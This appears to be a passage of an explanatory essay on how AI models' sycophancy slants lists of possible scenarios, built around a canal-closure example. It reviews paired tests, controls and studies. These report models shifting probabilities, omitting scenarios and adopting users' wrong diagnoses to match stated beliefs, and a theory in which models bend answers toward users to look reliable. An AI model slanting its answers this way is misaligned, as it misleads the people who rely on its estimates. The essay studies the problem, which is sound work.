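*THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as a change in the answer caused by the user stating a belief, so an answer can agree with the user without being sycophantic. For example, if the model gives reopening a 50% chance whoever asks, its answer to the manager who expects reopening isn't sycophantic.

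A stated belief can change a set in at least five ways. For the manager who expects reopening, these might be:

- Omission: the list leaves out CW.
- Order: CW comes last, after three versions of RK.
- Probability: RK gets 70% instead of 50%.
- Detail: RK gets a paragraph about salvage crews and convoys, and CW gets half a sentence. Tversky and Kahneman's results suggest that the detail will make RK seem likelier.
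- Weak rivals: CW happens only because every insurer goes bankrupt in the same week, so the manager can easily dismiss it.

Coverage detects only the omission. Coherence checks may detect none of the five, because a slanted list can still add up to 100%.

### A paired test

To measure the effect, the company can ask the same question in three separate conversations, changing only the user's stated belief. It asks neutrally, then as someone who expects the canal to reopen, then as someone who expects it to stay closed. Suppose the model's probabilities of reopening are 0.50, 0.70 and 0.35, respectively. The swing between the two stated beliefs is 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35.

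That number covers one possibility. The full lists might look like this:

| | Neutral | Expects reopening | Expects closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RK | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| PK | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| PW | 5% | not listed | 5% |
| CK | 5% | not listed | 20% |
| CW | 15% | 5% | 25% |
| Something else | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The total variation distance between the last two lists is 0.45. Coverage is 5/5 for the manager who expects closure and 3/5 for the one who expects reopening. The second manager didn't mention insurance, yet the probability of the listed scenarios in which insurers leave fell from 20% to 5%.

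Some of the difference could be chance, since a model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. So the company should run each version several times and check that the difference is larger than the usual gap between two replies to the neutral version.

### Flattery or evidence?

A user's belief can also be evidence. The manager who expects the canal to reopen may have talked to the salvage crew. Suppose such managers expect reopening 60% of the time when the canal is going to reopen, and 40% of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the manager's opinion should raise the probability of reopening from 50% to 60%, and the opposite opinion should lower it to 40%. A swing of 0.20 would then be justified, and only the other 0.15 would be excessive.

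Nobody knows the real percentages, so the test needs a control. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) adds a version in which someone else holds the belief. If the model gives reopening a 60% chance when an outsider expects it and 42% when an outsider expects closure, the outsider's belief shifts the estimate by 18 percentage points. If the shift is 35 points when the user holds the belief, the other 17 points depend on the belief being the user's own.

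Atwell and colleagues had models predict how conversations would end and judge whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. They measured shifts in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where a shift of 0.40 moves a probability from 50% to 60%. The user's belief shifted GPT-4o mini's estimates by 0.40 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 0.15. But most of GPT-4o mini's shift also appeared when a third party held the belief. The extra shift when the user held it was about the same in both models, at 0.08 and 0.07. In a small Llama model, a third party's belief had almost no effect, so the whole shift was specific to the user.

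Atwell and colleagues point out that subtracting the outsider's effect, as this control does, could also remove some sycophancy, because quoting one outside opinion may hint that the user shares it.

Newer models also respond to claims from many sources. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 had answered correctly. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it was the user's belief. The user's belief had somewhat more influence than a neutral third party's.

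They also told the models in one version of the prompt that the user would see the reply, and in the other that only a private grader would. The audience made little difference, which suggests that the models were giving the claim too much weight rather than seeking approval. However, they told the models in both versions that only correctness counted, which may have discouraged approval-seeking.

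A small swing can also mean that a model responds too little to good suggestions. When half of the suggestions were correct and half were wrong, Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78%. When the sources were described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%, so Opus 5 also failed to follow suggestions it should probably have accepted. The canal test should therefore include a version with real evidence, such as an announcement of a reopening date from the canal authority. A good model would change its answer a lot in response to the announcement and only a little in response to a hunch.

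*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) uses other wordings that could serve as controls. In one, the user admits to being wrong about such things almost every time. In another, the user only mentions that an answer is among the options. The second is useful because, as Wang and Stengel-Eskin suggested, merely mentioning a claim may make a model more likely to accept it. If adding "one possibility is that the canal reopens" raises the figure from 50% to 60%, half of the shift from 50% to 70% may have nothing to do with the user's belief.

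### How far do current models move?

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured the effect for 18 models on 349 factual claims. They wrote 32 prompts per claim, ranging from sceptical to convinced, and removed any that contained new evidence. Model judges estimated the probability implied by each prompt (v) and each reply (c). For each claim, they fitted the line

ln(c/(1 − c)) = α + β ln(v/(1 − v))

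The Pander Score is the average β multiplied by 100. It is 0 if the user's attitude has no effect on the model's answer, and 100 if the model's log-odds move as far as the user's. If the two managers sound 90% and 10% sure of reopening, their log-odds are 4.4 apart. The model's answers of 70% and 35% are 1.5 apart, so the score is about 33.

Results for six leading models in August 2026 were:

| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
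|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

The second column is probably more relevant to possibility sets, because people usually request them with an instruction. "Write five scenarios for our return to the canal in March" assumes the canal will be open in March. Botas and colleagues counted only instructions where accuracy clearly mattered, so the higher scores don't come from harmless requests such as arguments for a school debate. The size of the scores is less certain than the ranking, because one of the two main judges gave every model a higher instruction score than the other did, by 6 to 34 points.

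### Tests of whole lists

Few studies measure how a user's stated belief changes the whole set of possibilities a model offers. The closest is *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models 1,391 medical cases and asked for the five most likely diagnoses, in order. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms, and the model updated its list each time.

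On average, the patient's diagnosis moved to the top of the list in 23% of conversations. In another 20%, the top diagnosis changed to one that neither the model nor the patient had originally proposed. A test that tracked only the patient's diagnosis would miss that 20%. The models differed widely. When the patient claimed to have an invented disease, Gemma 3 27B put it first half the time and Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

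In one control, the patient asked a neutral question, and in another, the patient expressed mild doubt without naming a disease. Manoranjan and colleagues compared the first and last lists using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. For Claude Sonnet 5, the least sycophantic model in the study, the distance was 0.16 after neutral questions and 0.67 after doubt. Much of the change in a list may therefore be a response to the user's dissatisfaction, regardless of what the user believes.

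The patient in this study objects after seeing a list, while the managers in the canal test state their beliefs in the first message. Neither the distance nor the study's accuracy score, which counts only the top diagnosis, shows whether the correct diagnosis dropped off the list or only moved down.

A leaning stated in the user's first message also affects which considerations a model raises. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, wrote two opening messages for each of 30 decisions, one leaning each way, and checked the replies against a list of 201 considerations. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were 23 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the user's leaning. All 102 other models they tried raised more supporting considerations than opposing ones on average.

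This is good evidence of omission because the method is similar to measuring coverage against a reference list. But the study didn't include a neutral message, and the lists contain arguments rather than scenarios.

### Surer but no closer to the truth

A slanted set can mislead a careful reader even if everything in it is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a user who states a hypothesis and receives examples chosen to fit it. The user assumes the examples are a fair sample of reality and updates by Bayes' rule.

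Suppose the user has to guess a rule for sets of three numbers and has seen 2-4-6. The user gives equal probability to "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers", and mentions the first to the chatbot. The chatbot offers 8-10-12, which fits both rules. If the chatbot were picking at random from sets that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 might be ten times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one. A user who assumes it picks this way would raise the probability of the narrow rule from 50% to 91% after one such example, and to 99% after a second, even if the broad rule is the true one.

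If half of the users state one rule, half state the other, and each user gets examples that fit the rule they stated, both halves become surer of their own guess, but the average belief across all users stays at 50%. Unbiased examples would move everyone towards the truth. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) instead models a chatbot that gives whatever reply most raises the user's confidence, whether or not it is true.

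Batista and Griffiths tested their argument with 557 people in a preregistered experiment, meaning that they published their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. The true rule was "all even numbers". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and got another example from GPT-5.1. The researchers varied its instructions:

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
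|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to be enthusiastic and agreeable, and 11.8% found the rule.

The confidence results are clear, but the difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting examples could be due to chance. The gap between random examples and the chatbot's default behaviour is much larger, though that comparison was exploratory. The task also suits the argument unusually well, because people's natural guess is a special case of the true rule, so a chatbot can keep confirming the guess without ever giving a false example.

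The same could happen with the canal. If a manager expects it to reopen and the model lists ten past closures that ended within weeks, all ten may be real, but the manager would still be wrong to treat them as a fair sample.

### Can slanted advice still help?

Conlon and Schwardmann found a more encouraging result with about 1,500 people. Each person made ten of 30 possible decisions, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided after chatting with an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one, or neither.

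The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning. Even so, it reduced the gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, from about 1.03 without a chat. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would grow.

On questions with a correct answer, people's accuracy also improved by 0.12 standard deviations, which matters because people can converge on a bad choice. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced the gap by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Sycophancy therefore worked against convergence, but the ordinary chatbot's useful information outweighed it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it. People who often used AI converged more, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

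The two experiments are compatible, because a sycophantic adviser can be worse than an unbiased one and still better than none. In the number game, every participant had a chatbot, and the ordinary one did worse than random examples. In the decision study, the ordinary chatbot did better than no chatbot.

The chatbot could also contribute less in the number game, where it supplied only examples, than in the decision study, where it could explain a calculation or raise an argument the person had missed. Users' confidence rose after ordinary chats in both studies, so it is a poor guide to whether the advice helped.

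A slanted list may still mention something nobody at the freight company had considered. But if the managers count how many scenarios end in reopening and treat that count as evidence, they are making the mistake from the number game. Neither experiment tested lists of scenarios.

### What users reward and what they check

Users' ratings may not reveal when a model gives in to their beliefs. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for wrong answers, the "objective" version ended with 82% of its answers correct, the ordinary version with 60% and the most sycophantic with 9%. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version 3.8 for satisfaction and 3.7 for trust, compared with 4.4 and 4.3 for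 the ordinary version.

People may have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) kept the instructions on tone the same for a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. After 500 people had tried all three for personal advice, 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Agreement itself therefore seems to affect which chatbot people prefer, at least for personal advice.

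People may want only so much agreement. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the ordinary version and the sycophantic ones, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful. But post-training guided by ratings like these can push a model towards each user's view, much as typicality bias pushes it towards the same familiar answers for everyone.

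Checking answers can create a similar incentive. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, analyse a company that wants its model to look as reliable on a user's topic as it does in advertisements. Suppose a user expects the canal to stay closed for 10 weeks, but the model's evidence points to 20. A very reliable model would stay close to that evidence and answer perhaps 19. A less reliable one should give more weight to the user's expectation and answer perhaps 15, but it could exaggerate and say 17 to look more reliable.

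In one mathematical model, some exaggeration remains if users check every answer at the same rate. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often than others, an answer close to what they expect is less likely to expose the AI's weakness. The company then does best by moving some answers towards what the user already believes, such as from 15 weeks to 13, even though nobody rewards agreement directly.

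This theory about incentives doesn't show that any company trains its models this way, but it points to a risk in how the freight company might read a list. A manager who expects reopening will probably check the sources behind CW but accept RK unchecked. Checking randomly chosen scenarios would remove the advantage of comforting answers, though in the theory an incentive to exaggerate would remain.
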